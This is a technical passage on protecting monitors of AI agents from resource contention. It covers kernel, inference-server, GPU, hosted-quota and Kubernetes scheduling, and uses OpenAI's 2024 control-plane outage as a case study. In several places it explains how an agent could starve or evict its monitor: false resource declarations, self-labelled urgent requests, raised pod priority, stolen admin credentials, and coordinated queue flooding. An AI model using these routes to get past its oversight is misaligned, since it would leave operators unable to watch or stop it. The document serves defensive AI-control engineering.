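seL4's main attraction is the strength of the evidence that it enforces its rules. According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the version with scheduling contexts now has a proof of functional correctness on 64-bit RISC-V processors, and work on the proof for 64-bit Arm continues. Such a proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. It does not show how long the kernel's own operations take, which needs a separate timing analysis. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*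 reports that version 17.0.0 fixed problems in code outside the proofs, and that Anthropic found a number of them.

Most coding agents need Linux tools, so an operator can't simply move them to seL4. A more realistic option is to run Linux and the agents in a virtual machine on seL4, with the monitor outside the virtual machine. The company Neutrality is building a cloud-hosting platform on seL4 that separates customers' workloads in this way. Linux's own controls are the practical choice for most operators today.

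### AgentCgroup

A single memory limit for a whole container suits agents poorly, so Zheng and colleagues designed their controller, AgentCgroup, to give each shell command its own control group inside the agent's group. The controller intercepts each command, moves it into its new group, records its memory use and running time, and removes the group afterwards.

Small programs loaded into the kernel enforce the limits, so the controller does not have to wait for an ordinary process to wake up and respond. When memory runs short, these programs slow down low-priority commands and then freeze them, which preserves the agent's work.

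To evaluate the controller, Zheng and colleagues compared it with a setup that had no isolation between sessions. They replayed the recorded memory use of three agent sessions at 50 times normal speed on a machine with four cores and 16 GB of memory. One session had high priority and two had low priority, and their peaks added up to about 1,233 MB.

| Memory available | Measure | No isolation | AgentCgroup |
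|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 MB | Sessions that finished | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,300 MB | Time within which 95% of high-priority memory requests finished | 70.97 ms | 50.14 ms |

The second row shows a 29% reduction. With 1,100 MB, the controller slowed the low-priority sessions 239 times, and the high-priority session took 2.8% longer.

The results suggest that slowing agents can often replace killing them. They are weaker evidence that monitors can be protected, because the high-priority session was another agent and the 29% applies to the time needed to obtain memory, not to finish a check. The sessions were also recordings, so no agent could react to being slowed. Most importantly, the results don't include a comparison with Linux's existing settings. For a monitor with known needs, memory.min and a cap on the agents' parent group might work just as well, and they don't require the experimental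 kernel patches that AgentCgroup uses.

AgentCgroup also lets agents declare what resources they need. Before running a test suite, an agent can set a variable to "memory:high", and the controller gives that command a higher limit. If a command fails for lack of memory, the controller reports how much the command used and returns a suggestion to try less at once, such as running fewer tests. An honest declaration can be a better guide than past usage because an agent can usually identify a large test suite before running it.

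A misbehaving agent's declarations provide no protection, because the agent could declare every command large, or ignore the advice and try again. Declarations are safe only if they divide up a total that the agent cannot change. If the agent's whole group has a limit of 4 GB, a false declaration may let one command take memory from the agent's other commands, but not from the monitor. The operator should set the parent group's limit and the monitor's reservation without relying on agents' declarations.

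### What the agents and the monitor still share

A reservation of processor time guarantees time rather than a certain amount of work. According to Linux kernel documentation, control groups do not account for changes in processor speed. Other programs can also slow a task down through shared hardware.

Processors keep recently used data in *caches*, which are much faster than main memory, and several cores often share the larger ones. An agent that works through gigabytes of data can push the monitor's data out of a shared cache, so the monitor has to fetch it from main memory again. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes two remedies. The operating system can divide shared caches between programs, and it can clear the caches inside a core when it switches from one program to another. Both are intended mainly to stop programs from learning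 secrets through differences in how long memory access takes.

Cores also compete for *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which data can move to and from main memory. The control groups described here limit how much memory agents occupy, but not how fast they read and write it. Some server processors can divide up caches and memory bandwidth, and Linux controls this through a separate interface.

Interference that makes a monitor's check need 50% more processor time can double the longest delay. Suppose a check usually needs 8 milliseconds of processor time and the monitor has reserved 10 in every 100. The check finishes within 100 milliseconds. If interference raises the time it needs to 12 milliseconds, the monitor uses up its 10 and may have to wait for the next period to finish, so the check could take up to 200 milliseconds. The operator should therefore measure the monitor's running time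 while agents are using memory heavily, and reserve enough processor time to cover it.

Agents and monitors also share the kernel's locks, and a task starved of processor time may be holding one (*Using DL servers for FIFO tasks starvation avoidance*, Linux Plumbers Conference, 2024). An agent with a very low weight could delay a monitor by holding a lock the monitor needs, for example while both use the same directory. Giving agents almost no processor time can therefore be worse for the monitor than giving them a modest share.

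### Moving the monitor to another machine

Running the monitor on a separate machine avoids all of this interference and also helps with failures that no reservation can prevent. If the kernel crashes or an agent gains administrator rights, a monitor on the same machine may stop working when the operator needs it. A monitor on another machine can at least detect that the first has stopped responding. A second virtual machine on the same hardware offers less protection, because it may still share caches, memory bandwidth and a power supply with the agents.

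Moving the monitor to another machine requires extra hardware and makes the monitor depend on the network. It can track what agents do only if a program on their machine sends it the records. That program still needs processor time and memory when the agents are busiest, and so does any local program that carries out stop orders.

Most operators should probably leave only these two small programs on the agents' machine and run the monitor elsewhere. Both programs have simple, predictable needs, so a core of their own, a few hundred megabytes of memory claimed at startup, and a firm cap on the agents' parent group should be enough. The monitor should treat a missing report as a warning, because a crashed or starved program cannot send reports.

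## Reserving model inference for monitors

A monitor with its own processor core and memory can still respond late. If the monitor is a language model, most of its computation runs on a model server, and agents often send their requests to the same server. A short check may then wait behind prompts ten times its length.

### How a model server handles requests

New requests wait in a queue until the server has room to add them to the *batch*, the set of requests it processes together. *FlowPrefill* (Hsieh, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes the two phases that follow. In *prefill*, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In *decode*, it generates the rest one token at a time. Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, whereas decode is limited by how fast the GPU can load the model's weights from memory, which it must do for every token.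 Servers use batches because decoding many requests at once takes little longer than decoding one.

Both phases fill the *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results for every token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Each request's cache stays in GPU memory until the request finishes.

A check can therefore wait in the queue for cache space, in prefill behind longer prompts, or in decode when the server pauses generation to process another request's prompt.

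Suppose a server processes 4,000 prompt tokens a second and generates 50 tokens a second for each request. When the server is idle, a check with a 4,000-token prompt and a 50-token verdict takes two seconds. The server takes requests in order of arrival and processes every prompt it has room for before it continues generating output.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The check arrives and waits, because the cache is full. An agent's 40,000-token prompt is ahead of it and another agent's 20,000-token prompt is behind it. |
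| 6 s | Earlier requests finish and free enough cache for all three. The server starts reading the 40,000-token prompt. |
| 16 s | The server starts reading the check. |
| 17 s | The first token of the verdict is ready, but the server reads the 20,000-token prompt before writing the rest. |
| 22 s | The server continues the verdict. |
| 23 s | The verdict is complete. |

### Remedies inside the server

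Putting checks at the front of the queue, the obvious remedy, takes almost no resources but doesn't help on this server. The server would process the check at second 6, then spend 15 seconds processing the two agents' prompts, and still complete the verdict at second 23. The table adds further remedies one at a time.

| Arrangement, each added to those above it | Verdict complete after |
|---|---|
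| Order of arrival | 23 s |
| Checks first in the queue | 23 s |
| Prompts split into 400-token chunks | 12 s |
| Verdict of a single token | 7 s |
| Cache space reserved for checks | 1 s |

With *chunked prefill*, the server reads 400 tokens of a long prompt, writes one token for every request in the batch, and then reads the next 400. Each chunk takes a tenth of a second, so the remaining 49 tokens of the verdict take about five seconds. A one-token verdict avoids this delay because prefill produces the first token.

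Smaller chunks let urgent requests start sooner but waste computing power. The GPU has to start more operations, reload the cache of earlier chunks for each new chunk, and leave part of its capacity unused. In tests by Hsieh and colleagues, chunks of 2,048 tokens served mixed traffic better than chunks of 8,192 at lower request rates, but the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed as the rate rose.

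FlowPrefill leaves prompts whole and interrupts the computation between *operators*, the individual steps within each layer of the model. When an urgent request arrives, the scheduler sets a signal, and the server finishes the current operator, pauses the long prompt, keeping the work done so far, and starts the urgent request. In all the measurements, the urgent request waited less than 4.5 milliseconds for this.

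Hsieh and colleagues replayed production traffic that mixed short chats with long documents, and measured the highest request rate at which 90% of requests got their first token on time. FlowPrefill handled 4.7 to 5.6 times the rate of a system that processed requests in order of arrival. When that system used 2,048-token chunks and ordered requests by deadline, FlowPrefill handled at most twice its rate, so chunks and deadlines alone provide much of the benefit.

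One of FlowPrefill's scheduling rules would harm oversight. The scheduler picks the request with the earliest deadline, but moves any request it predicts will miss its deadline behind all the others. This raises the number of requests that finish on time. But an agent waiting for a blocking monitor still needs the verdict after the deadline, and a late warning from an after-the-fact monitor is better than none. Operators who use such a scheduler should exempt monitors' checks from this rule.

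The server must also identify which requests are checks, for example by the sender's key. If agents can label their own requests, a misbehaving agent can label all of them urgent.

#### Making room in the cache

A check also needs cache space, which neither priority nor chunks provide. The server can make space by evicting an agent's request. It then either copies that request's cache to ordinary memory and back, or discards the cache and recomputes it later. In the example, discarding the cache of a 40,000-token session would let the check start at once, but rereading the session later would take ten seconds.

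Frequent evictions can waste more work than they save. *ProServe* (2025) notes that letting priority requests interrupt others puts more pressure on the cache, which causes more evictions. *Cascade* (2026) reports that, without a further safeguard, its eviction method restarted 18% to 20% of requests and often recomputed more tokens than it gained. Cascade therefore compares the size of the waiting request with the work an eviction would discard. Under this rule, a short check will often be too small to justify evicting a long session, so an operator who wants checks to go first has to accept some wasted work.

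*Mitigating KV Cache Competition to Enhance User Experience in LLM Inference* (2025) ranks requests for preemption by their latency targets, the time they still need and the cache they occupy. To make room for a monitor's check, it is usually best to preempt the smallest request that frees enough space, unless that request is about to finish.

Reserving cache space avoids evictions altogether and takes little memory if the checks are short. Ten simultaneous checks of 4,000 tokens each need as much space as one 40,000-token agent session. Ten checks of 32,000 tokens each need eight times as much.

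If demand is hard to predict, the reserve can adjust itself. *Valve* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system in which urgent and best-effort models share GPUs. When urgent requests fill 90% of their reserve, the system multiplies its size. When the pressure ends, it gives space back one block at a time, so the reserve grows quickly but shrinks slowly. Liu and colleagues also tested a fixed division of memory, which caused little interference but cut best-effort output by between 9% and 100% on four workloads with bursty memory use. A fixed reserve for a monitor should reduce best-effort output much less, because the operator can cap the length and number of checks.

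#### Places in the batch

Servers also limit the number of requests in a batch. If agents' requests fill every place, a check has to wait even when cache is free. Reserving two of 64 places for checks takes at most about 3% of the server's text-generation capacity away from the agents.

A server can also reserve part of each round of work. *Beyond Greedy Chunking* (2026) first sets aside a budget for writing tokens, then divides the rest among waiting prompts, starting with those most at risk of being late. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) handles more than two priority levels and reserves headroom that shrinks exponentially from one level to the next. An operator could put blocking monitors first, after-the-fact monitors second and agents last.

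### Checks that need less from the server

Designers can also reduce how much computation a monitor needs. Uber checks messages to and from its customer-facing agents with a blocking monitor that runs on dedicated accelerators. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes what keeps it fast. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and its verdict is a single token. About 93% of the input is instructions and policies that are the same for every request, so the server can cache its work on them and process only the new part.

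At loads of 5 to 50 requests a second on one accelerator, the median check took between 19 and 25 milliseconds. The 99th-percentile time rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds. These figures exclude network delays.

This speed depends on the shared instructions staying in the cache. If the monitor ran on the same server as agents and their requests pushed the instructions out, the monitor would have to process about 14 times as much input for each check. A cache reservation should therefore cover the monitor's instructions as well as its current requests.

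The server rejects any prompt over 4,096 tokens before it reaches the accelerator, which affected 2.1% of production traffic. These rejections protect the other checks, but the operator needs a rule for handling messages that don't get a verdict. Uber's monitor also doesn't inspect the agents' intermediate actions. A monitor that reads a coding agent's growing transcript would have more new text to process in every check and would probably be slower.

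Some monitors do not use the agents' GPUs. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) splits its checks between an ordinary processor and a neural processing unit, a chip designed to run small models. The paper reports typical delays of 200 to 600 milliseconds for guard models that write out their verdicts.

The opposite approach is to build the monitor into the agent's own model. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a small *probe* that reads the internal states the model already computes as it writes, and estimates how risky the text is. Such a monitor sends no separate requests, so it never waits in a queue. If the server slows down, the agent and the probe slow down together, so the probe can't fall behind. But it only works on models whose internals the operator can access. It also monitors only what the model writes, not what a command then does, so it can't replace a monitor that checks the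 results of actions.

### When two models share a GPU

An operator may run a small monitor model and the agents' model on separate servers that share one GPU. The order of work then depends on the GPU as well as on each server's queue. A GPU runs *kernels*, short routines that each perform a step such as multiplying two matrices. Software usually sends the GPU many kernels ahead of time, so an urgent kernel may have to wait for them.

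How long a monitor's request waits depends on what the scheduler can interrupt. *XSched* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of interruption and reports delays measured with best-effort kernels that took half a millisecond each. The software had already sent up to eight of these kernels to the accelerator.

| What the scheduler can hold back or stop | Delay in 99% of cases |
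|---|---|
| Kernels it has not yet sent | About 4 ms |
| Also kernels it has sent but that have not started | About 0.5 ms |
| Also the kernel that is running | 0.032 ms |

The first two delays can be much longer with language models. Liu and colleagues point out that model servers often bundle all the kernels for one step into a single unit, so a scheduler that can't interrupt running work has to wait for the whole step to finish. Even stopping between layers can take hundreds of milliseconds while a model reads a 32,000-token prompt. Stopping a running kernel avoids this wait, and *GPREEMPT* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports doing so within 40 microseconds.

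#### Partitions and turns

*Berth* (Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares many ways of sharing a GPU between urgent requests and best-effort work such as training. *Time-slicing*, the default on NVIDIA's GPUs, gives each program turns of about two milliseconds. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs programs side by side, and NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into as many as seven fixed partitions.

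The paper's own system, Berth, builds on time-slicing. It holds back new best-effort kernels while an urgent request is in progress and limits their queue to about one millisecond of work at other times. It also shortens the best-effort program's turns to half a millisecond. The table gives averages over 31 test scenarios with image and text models.

| Method | Urgent requests on time | Best-effort speed, compared with running alone |
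|---|---|---|
| MPS | 3.8% | 84% |
| Time-slicing | 48.9% | 51% |
| MIG | 88.4% | 14% |
| Berth | 95.8% | 48% |
| Urgent requests alone | 97.9% | None |

In the scenarios that XSched could run, it completed 81.9% of urgent requests on time, compared with 95.5% for Berth, with best-effort work running at the same speed under both. Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested only XSched's first level, so the result is little evidence of how its faster levels would perform.

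The differences were larger when the urgent work was a language model that had to produce each token within 25 milliseconds. In every test with only one kind of urgent service, Berth met the targets for at least 99.8% of requests, while training ran at 17% to 38% of its normal speed. With time-slicing or MPS, the slowest service met its targets for at most 3.1% of requests. MIG usually did well, but at high load one model ran too slowly on its one-seventh of the GPU and missed every target.

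These figures depend heavily on the hardware. On a newer GPU, time-slicing met the targets for 91.3% of requests to small language models, but for at most 46.3% of requests to a model with 7 billion parameters. An operator should therefore measure the monitor's delays with the actual GPU and models before choosing a method.

*LithOS* (Coppock, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a system that splits each kernel into pieces it can schedule separately, and lends idle parts of the GPU to whichever program can use them. When several models answered requests on one GPU, the slowest responses were 13 times faster than under MPS and three times faster than under the best competing system. The second comparison is more informative because MPS protects urgent work so poorly. The paper also notes that changing MIG's partitions takes more than five seconds. Partitions therefore suit a monitor with steady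 needs better than one whose load jumps during an incident.

Berth doesn't manage memory capacity. It also doesn't protect against a hostile program, because any program that runs its own code on the GPU could lengthen its own turns. An agent that writes and runs GPU code should therefore not share a GPU with its monitor under Berth. Of these methods, MIG's hardware partitions offer the strongest separation.

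#### Evidence from production

Most of these results come from experiments on one or two GPUs, but Valve has run on 8,054 GPUs in production. When an urgent request arrives, Valve pauses the best-effort model within a millisecond. It resumes that model only after the urgent model has been idle for twice the longest gap between its tokens, so each urgent request causes at most one interruption. If the urgent model needs memory, Valve takes it from the paused model, which later recomputes what it lost.

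In a replay of ten pairs of production workloads, Valve ran urgent requests on the same GPUs as best-effort work. Compared with running alone, the urgent requests' time to first token rose by less than 5%, and their time per token rose by less than 2%. Valve's best-effort work would have needed 2,170 more GPUs without this sharing.

An operator could treat the monitor as the urgent model and the agents' model as best-effort. Valve would then stop every agent on that GPU whenever the monitor had work. That is acceptable if the monitor is busy 5% of the time, but if it is busy half the time, the agents lose more than half their speed.

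### Hosted models and account quotas

An operator who rents a model from a provider can't reorder the provider's queue, so they have to work with accounts, quotas and purchased capacity. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* recommends running agents of different priority levels in separate runtime environments, so that background agents can't use the resources of more important ones.

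Running a monitor in a separate runtime doesn't reserve model capacity for it. On Amazon's Bedrock service, all the agents in an account share that capacity, so they could use up the quota and leave none for the monitor. Separate keys have the same weakness unless the provider gives each key its own limit, but they show who used what and let the operator revoke one key without affecting the others.

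Suppose an account may use 2 million tokens a minute, and the allowance renews at the start of each minute. Fifty agent requests of 40,000 tokens each use all of it. If they arrive in the first ten seconds, a monitor's check may have to wait 50 seconds, whatever its priority.

The operator can prevent this with a *gateway*, a program that all the agents' model requests must pass through. If the gateway limits the agents to 1.8 million tokens a minute, 200,000 remain for the monitor, enough for 50 checks of 4,000 tokens each. The gateway must count each request's tokens before sending it, including the longest answer the request allows, because counting afterwards can be too late to keep the agents within their limit. The agents also must not have a key that lets them bypass the gateway. The monitor should send its own requests directly to the provider so that they don't wait behind the agents'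 requests at the gateway.

AWS recommends *provisioned throughput* for work that needs predictable speed. The customer buys a fixed amount of model capacity, which stays available when demand from other customers is high. This comes closest to a true reservation on a hosted model, but the operator pays for it even when the monitor is idle. It protects the monitor only if access rules keep agents from using the same capacity. The operator also has to decide what happens to checks that exceed the purchased amount.

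AWS also suggests combining measurements such as token use and queue length into an alarm that automatically denies tools to low-priority agents. This form of mode switch frees capacity for a blocking monitor and also reduces the monitor's work, because agents without tools have no actions to check. But the alarm goes off only when a shortage is already building, so it can't replace a reservation.

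The AWS guidance is meant to keep user-facing agents responsive when background agents are busy, and it doesn't mention monitors. An operator who follows it literally might put monitors in the top level with user-facing agents. A rush of users would then slow the monitors when they had the most to check, so monitors need their own level.

A separate account gives the monitor its own quota, so the monitor can still run if a thief uses up the agents' quota. It doesn't help if the provider is overloaded or unavailable. To cover those cases, the operator needs a second provider or a small monitor model on its own hardware.

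### A dedicated pool or a shared one

Operators with several model servers can reserve some servers for monitors, or let monitors and agents share the same servers and prioritize the monitors' requests. The difference in speed between these two options depends mostly on how long a piece of the agents' work runs before the server can switch to a monitor's check.

Suppose one server receives three checks a minute that take two seconds on average, and agent requests that take ten seconds on average and keep it busy 80% of the time. As in the earlier queueing model, a request in progress still needs its full average time, and for simplicity the server handles one request at a time. A new check finds an agent's request in progress 80% of the time, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 seconds to its average wait. It finds another check in progress 10% of the time, which adds 0.2 seconds. It also waits for any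 checks already in line, which adds a tenth of the average wait W:

W = 8.2 + 0.1 × W

The average wait is therefore 9.1 seconds, and the check finishes after about 11. If the server can switch every tenth of a second, the 8 seconds drop to 0.04 seconds.

| Arrangement | Average time for a check |
|---|---|
| Shared server, order of arrival | 84 s |
| Shared server, checks first, agents' requests run to the end | 11 s |
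| Shared server, checks first, server can switch every 0.1 s | 2.3 s |
| Dedicated server | 2.2 s |

A dedicated server sits idle 90% of the time and is hardly faster than a shared server that can switch quickly. Low use is common on hardware that companies keep ready for urgent requests. Coppock and colleagues found that the GPUs in one of Meta's advertising services were busy only 27% of the time on average.

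A shared pool can also give monitors more capacity in an emergency. If a dedicated server can handle 30 checks a minute, a jump to 40 overloads it. A shared pool of ten such servers could handle 300 by setting aside the agents' requests.

A dedicated pool is useful more for protecting monitors from faults than for making them faster. An agent's request that crashes a shared server also stops the checks running on it. Giving monitors priority on a shared server works only if the scheduler, eviction rules, cache reserve and labels are all correct, and a mistake in any of them may go unnoticed until the first overload. A dedicated pool still works when the agents' servers are full, broken or misconfigured, and the operator can confirm this more easily.

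Combining the two gives monitors most of the advantages of both. In *Enabling Mixed-Criticality Applications for the Versal AI-Engines*, Sprave, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) built such a system on an accelerator whose processing units, or tiles, can't interrupt a running task. In its smallest version, one tile runs only critical tasks, one runs only less critical tasks, and a third normally runs less critical tasks but can take critical ones. In a test with self-driving software, the system reduced idle time by 65.5% compared with separate accelerators and doubled the output of less critical work.

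Because running tasks can't be interrupted, the system must switch the flexible server to critical work early enough for the longest task to finish first. The latest time to switch is the deadline minus the longest task's running time, the critical task's maximum running time and a small overhead. Suppose a check on a model server has a 30-second deadline and takes at most two seconds, while agent requests take at most ten. Ignoring overhead, the system must switch the flexible server within 30 − 2 − 10 = 18 seconds of the check's arrival. If a single agent request could run for two minutes without interruption, the flexible server would be useless for that check.

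The best arrangement for most operators with their own GPUs is probably a small dedicated pool for ordinary checks, with any overflow given priority on the agents' servers. The monitor's model has to be loaded on those servers beforehand, because loading it during an incident would add a delay. The most urgent checks shouldn't be part of the overflow, since the agents are overloading those servers.

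## Keeping control planes and management networks reachable

A stop order needs very little computing power, but it can still fail if the software that carries it out is too busy to respond. On a large installation, this software is usually the *control plane*, which starts, stops and configures workloads, while the *data plane* runs them. In Kubernetes, an operator removes an agent by sending a delete request to one of the control plane's *API servers*. If the agent launches containers for its subagents, its requests to do so go to the same servers.

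### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI runs hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, each a group of machines with its own control plane. On 11 December 2024, the control planes of most of its large clusters failed, and all its services were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the cause was a new telemetry service meant to give engineers detailed measurements of the control planes.

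The tool's configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If the work per request is proportional to the number of nodes, the total load grows with the square of that number, so a production cluster with 50 times as many nodes as a test cluster has 2,500 times the load. OpenAI had tried the tool in a test cluster the day before and seen no problem.

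*Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) describes a common way for telemetry to create this much load. Each node runs a copy of the tool, which requests a list of the pods on that node. (A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes places together.) The database behind the API servers doesn't index pods by node, so each request may require listing every pod in the cluster and then discarding nearly all of them. Mauskop works at Render, a hosting company where a telemetry service overloaded several control planes in May 2024.

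| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | Engineers merge the change that introduces the telemetry service |
| 2:51 pm | The rollout to all clusters begins |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Engineers identify the root cause, and customers start to see minor problems |
| 3:20 pm | The rollout ends |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers begin to move traffic away from the affected clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The effect on customers peaks |
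| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 pm | The last cluster recovers |

Customers noticed the failure late because of caching in the *Domain Name System* (DNS), which programs use to look up each other's network addresses by name. OpenAI's DNS depended on the control plane, but each node kept copies of recent answers, so services kept working until those copies expired over the next 20 minutes. The rollout continued in the meantime because OpenAI was monitoring the health of its services more closely than that of its clusters. Once the copies expired, the nodes sent many more queries to the DNS servers, adding to the load on the control plane.

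To end the overload, engineers had to delete the telemetry service, but they could only do so through the API servers it was overloading. They simultaneously made the clusters smaller so that fewer nodes sent requests, blocked network access to the administrative interfaces to keep out new expensive requests, and gave the API servers more capacity to work through the pending ones. They eventually regained enough control to delete the service. Some clusters stayed degraded even then, because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time.

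The engineers knew the cause three minutes after the first alert, so faster diagnosis would have gained little. But they needed another 80 minutes to recover the first cluster and more than four hours to recover the last. They lacked a way to send the repair order that did not depend on the overloaded servers.

The outage also shows that an oversight tool can itself use too many resources. Before the rollout, OpenAI had checked how much processor time and memory the telemetry service would use, but not how much work it would cause for the API servers. Per-machine limits also miss this work, since they count only what a program uses on its own machine. A monitor for AI agents could easily cause the same problem. If it lists every container in the cluster whenever an agent starts one, ten times as many agents cause a hundred times the work. Monitors therefore need a limit on their requests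 to each shared server, as well as a reservation.

Mauskop disputes one detail of OpenAI's explanation. DNS servers in Kubernetes depend on the API servers only when starting up, and can answer queries without them. Render's engineers learned this in January 2022, when they restarted control-plane machines during an overload. The DNS servers ran on those machines and could not start again, and services that had been running normally began to fail. Render then moved DNS to other machines, and customers' services kept running during the telemetry overload of May 2024.

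Mauskop suspects that OpenAI's DNS servers also restarted. An engineer writing on ahmet.im instead presumes that OpenAI used a custom DNS server, because the usual one keeps giving out old answers when it loses contact with the API servers. OpenAI's account doesn't settle the question. Either way, moving DNS off the control plane would have kept more services running, but it would not have let the engineers delete the telemetry service any sooner.

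### The promised remedies

OpenAI announced five measures.

| Measure | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Roll out changes in phases and monitor the control planes as well as the services | The change reached every cluster in 29 minutes |
| Run tests without the control plane, and deliberately roll out bad changes | Testing had not revealed the danger |
| Create emergency access to the API servers | Engineers could not send the repair order |
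| Make the data plane independent of the control plane | Services failed when DNS did |
| Improve caching and limit request rates during startup | Recovering clusters overloaded themselves again |

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) points out that phased rollouts, by spreading a change over time, make the early signs of trouble smaller and the trouble harder to connect with the change. Emergency access matters most for oversight, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no such mechanism at the time of the incident.

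OpenAI does not seem to have reported completing the five measures, and its accounts of later outages offer only indirect evidence of whether it did. In June 2025 an automatic update cut many GPU machines off from the network, and OpenAI wrote that recovery took longer because it had no emergency tool for reconnecting them. This was not the tool it had promised in 2024, so the company may still have kept its promise, but the outage shows that emergency access to one part of a system does not cover the others.

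A month later, a faulty change reached a control plane that mainly managed low-priority work. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), it also managed some production models, which became less reliable. An operator who gives agents a separate cluster should check that no monitor is running in that cluster.

In the outage that OpenAI (2026) describes, an internal service again used up shared capacity, this time by repeatedly opening connections to a system that other services relied on. Separately, the system behind the rate limits for the coding agent Codex became unhealthy and in effect failed closed, so Codex requests returned an error that means the user has sent too many. If a monitor's requests pass through the same rate limiter as the agents' requests, a fault in the limiter can block the monitor even when there is plenty of capacity.

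### Which workloads may evict others

When a cluster is full, its control plane has to select which workloads to run. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google's cluster manager, Borg, does this. Borg groups priorities into bands, with monitoring at the top, followed by production, batch and best-effort work. If a high-priority task needs a machine, Borg can kill lower-priority tasks to make room.

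Borg does not let production tasks evict one another, because a task could otherwise push out one of slightly lower priority, which would then push out a third, and so on through the cluster. Small differences in priority are still useful elsewhere. In one Google system for large-scale data processing, the controlling task ranks slightly above its workers. Similarly, all agents could run in a low priority band, with every monitor above them.

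High priority gets a monitor a place but doesn't start it immediately. A Borg task typically took about 25 seconds to start, mostly because Borg had to install its software. Borg can avoid the search for space with an *alloc*, which keeps resources on a machine reserved even when nothing is using them, including while a task restarts. For example, an alloc can hold resources for a program that copies a web server's logs from the local disk to safer storage. An audit log for agents needs a similar program that copies records continuously, because tasks that asked for a warning before eviction received one only about 80% of the time.

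Kubernetes has similar rules. Administrators define *priority classes*, each with a number up to one billion. Kubernetes reserves higher numbers for its built-in classes, which are for critical parts of the system. If a pod doesn't fit anywhere, the scheduler looks for a node where evicting lower-priority pods would make room. Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption* lists several limits on this that could affect a monitor:

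- Evicted pods get 30 seconds by default to finish their work, and the monitor has to wait for them. A shorter period for agents speeds this up but gives them less time to save anything.
- When a node runs short of memory, Kubernetes first considers whether a pod is using more than it requested, and only then its priority. A monitor that requested 1 GB and uses 1.5 GB can lose its place to an agent that requested 4 GB and uses 3.9 GB.
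- If a rule requires the monitor to run next to a particular lower-priority agent, the scheduler won't evict any pods from that agent's node. It tests whether the monitor could run there with all lower-priority pods gone, and without the agent the rule fails.

#### When agents can choose their own priority

Whoever creates a pod can set its priority in the pod's description. Suppose a monitor has priority 1,000,000, and an agent launches helpers with priority 1,000,000,000. In a full cluster, the helpers can evict the monitor, which can't evict them to get back in. The agent might do this without intending any harm, because raising its helpers' priority is an obvious way to get the task done if they are stuck waiting for space.

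The Kubernetes documentation warns that a malicious user could do this wherever some users are untrusted, and recommends a *ResourceQuota*, which limits who may use a priority class and how much they may run in it. Borg enforces such a limit by giving each user a quota of processor time, memory and other resources at a given priority, and it immediately rejects any job that exceeds the quota. Google limits production quota to what its machines have, so a job within its production quota will normally run. At the lowest priority, every user has unlimited quota but no assurance of getting any resources.

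Agents should get their quota only in a low-priority class, and they must not be able to change it. Monitors also need a quota in their own class, because otherwise a faulty monitor that kept launching copies of itself could evict every agent in the cluster.

### Sharing out the API servers

Pod priority determines which workloads get machines, but not whose requests an API server handles first, which was OpenAI's problem. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* describes a separate mechanism for ordering those requests.

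An API server limits how many requests it handles at once. The mechanism divides this total, counted in *seats*, among several priority levels. If a server has 600 seats and a level for oversight holds a tenth of the shares, oversight gets 60 seats that requests at other levels can't take. Most requests occupy one seat, but a request that lists many objects occupies more because it puts an especially heavy load on the server.

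Levels can lend idle seats to each other, and the server adjusts the loans periodically. The oversight level would often lend its seats, since monitors may be quiet for hours. In a sudden emergency, it might have to wait for the next adjustment to get them back. An administrator can prevent this by setting the level's lendable share to zero.

The server assigns each request to a level based mainly on who sent it and what they requested. An agent therefore can't raise its own level by changing a label, as it might with pod priority, but it could by using stolen credentials. Requests from the administrator group system:masters are exempt from all these limits, and the server starts on them immediately. The same applies to requests from an agent running with that group's credentials.

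The default levels don't separate monitors from agents. Requests from programs running in pods normally share one low-priority level, and commands from people without special privileges share another with all remaining traffic. A monitor that runs as an ordinary pod would therefore compete with the agents until somebody gave it its own level.

#### Fair queues within a level

Within a level, *fair queueing* keeps one sender from crowding out the rest. The server divides requests into flows, for example by user, and assigns each flow a small set of queues, called a hand. With 128 queues and hands of eight, a light user is crowded out only if heavy users occupy all eight queues in the light user's hand. According to the documentation, the chance of this is about three in a million with four heavy users and 2.7% with 16.

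The protection disappears when many agents misbehave together. If a hundred agents with separate usernames all flood the server, each queue has about a 99.8% chance of being assigned to at least one of them, and the monitor has about a 99% chance of finding all its queues busy. Treating all the agents as a single flow protects the monitor, but one faulty agent can then crowd out the others. Giving the monitor a separate level protects it without that drawback.

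#### When a monitor's request waits for itself

Kubernetes can be configured to require an outside program's approval before it carries out a request, which makes this a natural place for a blocking monitor. But the arrangement can deadlock. Suppose ten agents each ask to start a container, and their requests fill all ten seats in a level. The server sends each request to the monitor and waits for a verdict. To reach one, the monitor has to check what else the agent is running, so it queries the same server, and its query is assigned to the same level. The query can't get a seat until one of the ten requests finishes, and none of them can finish without a verdict.

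The remedy is to put the monitor's queries in a higher level than the requests it reviews. If those requests can come from any level, the monitor's queries have to be exempt.

#### What fair queueing leaves out

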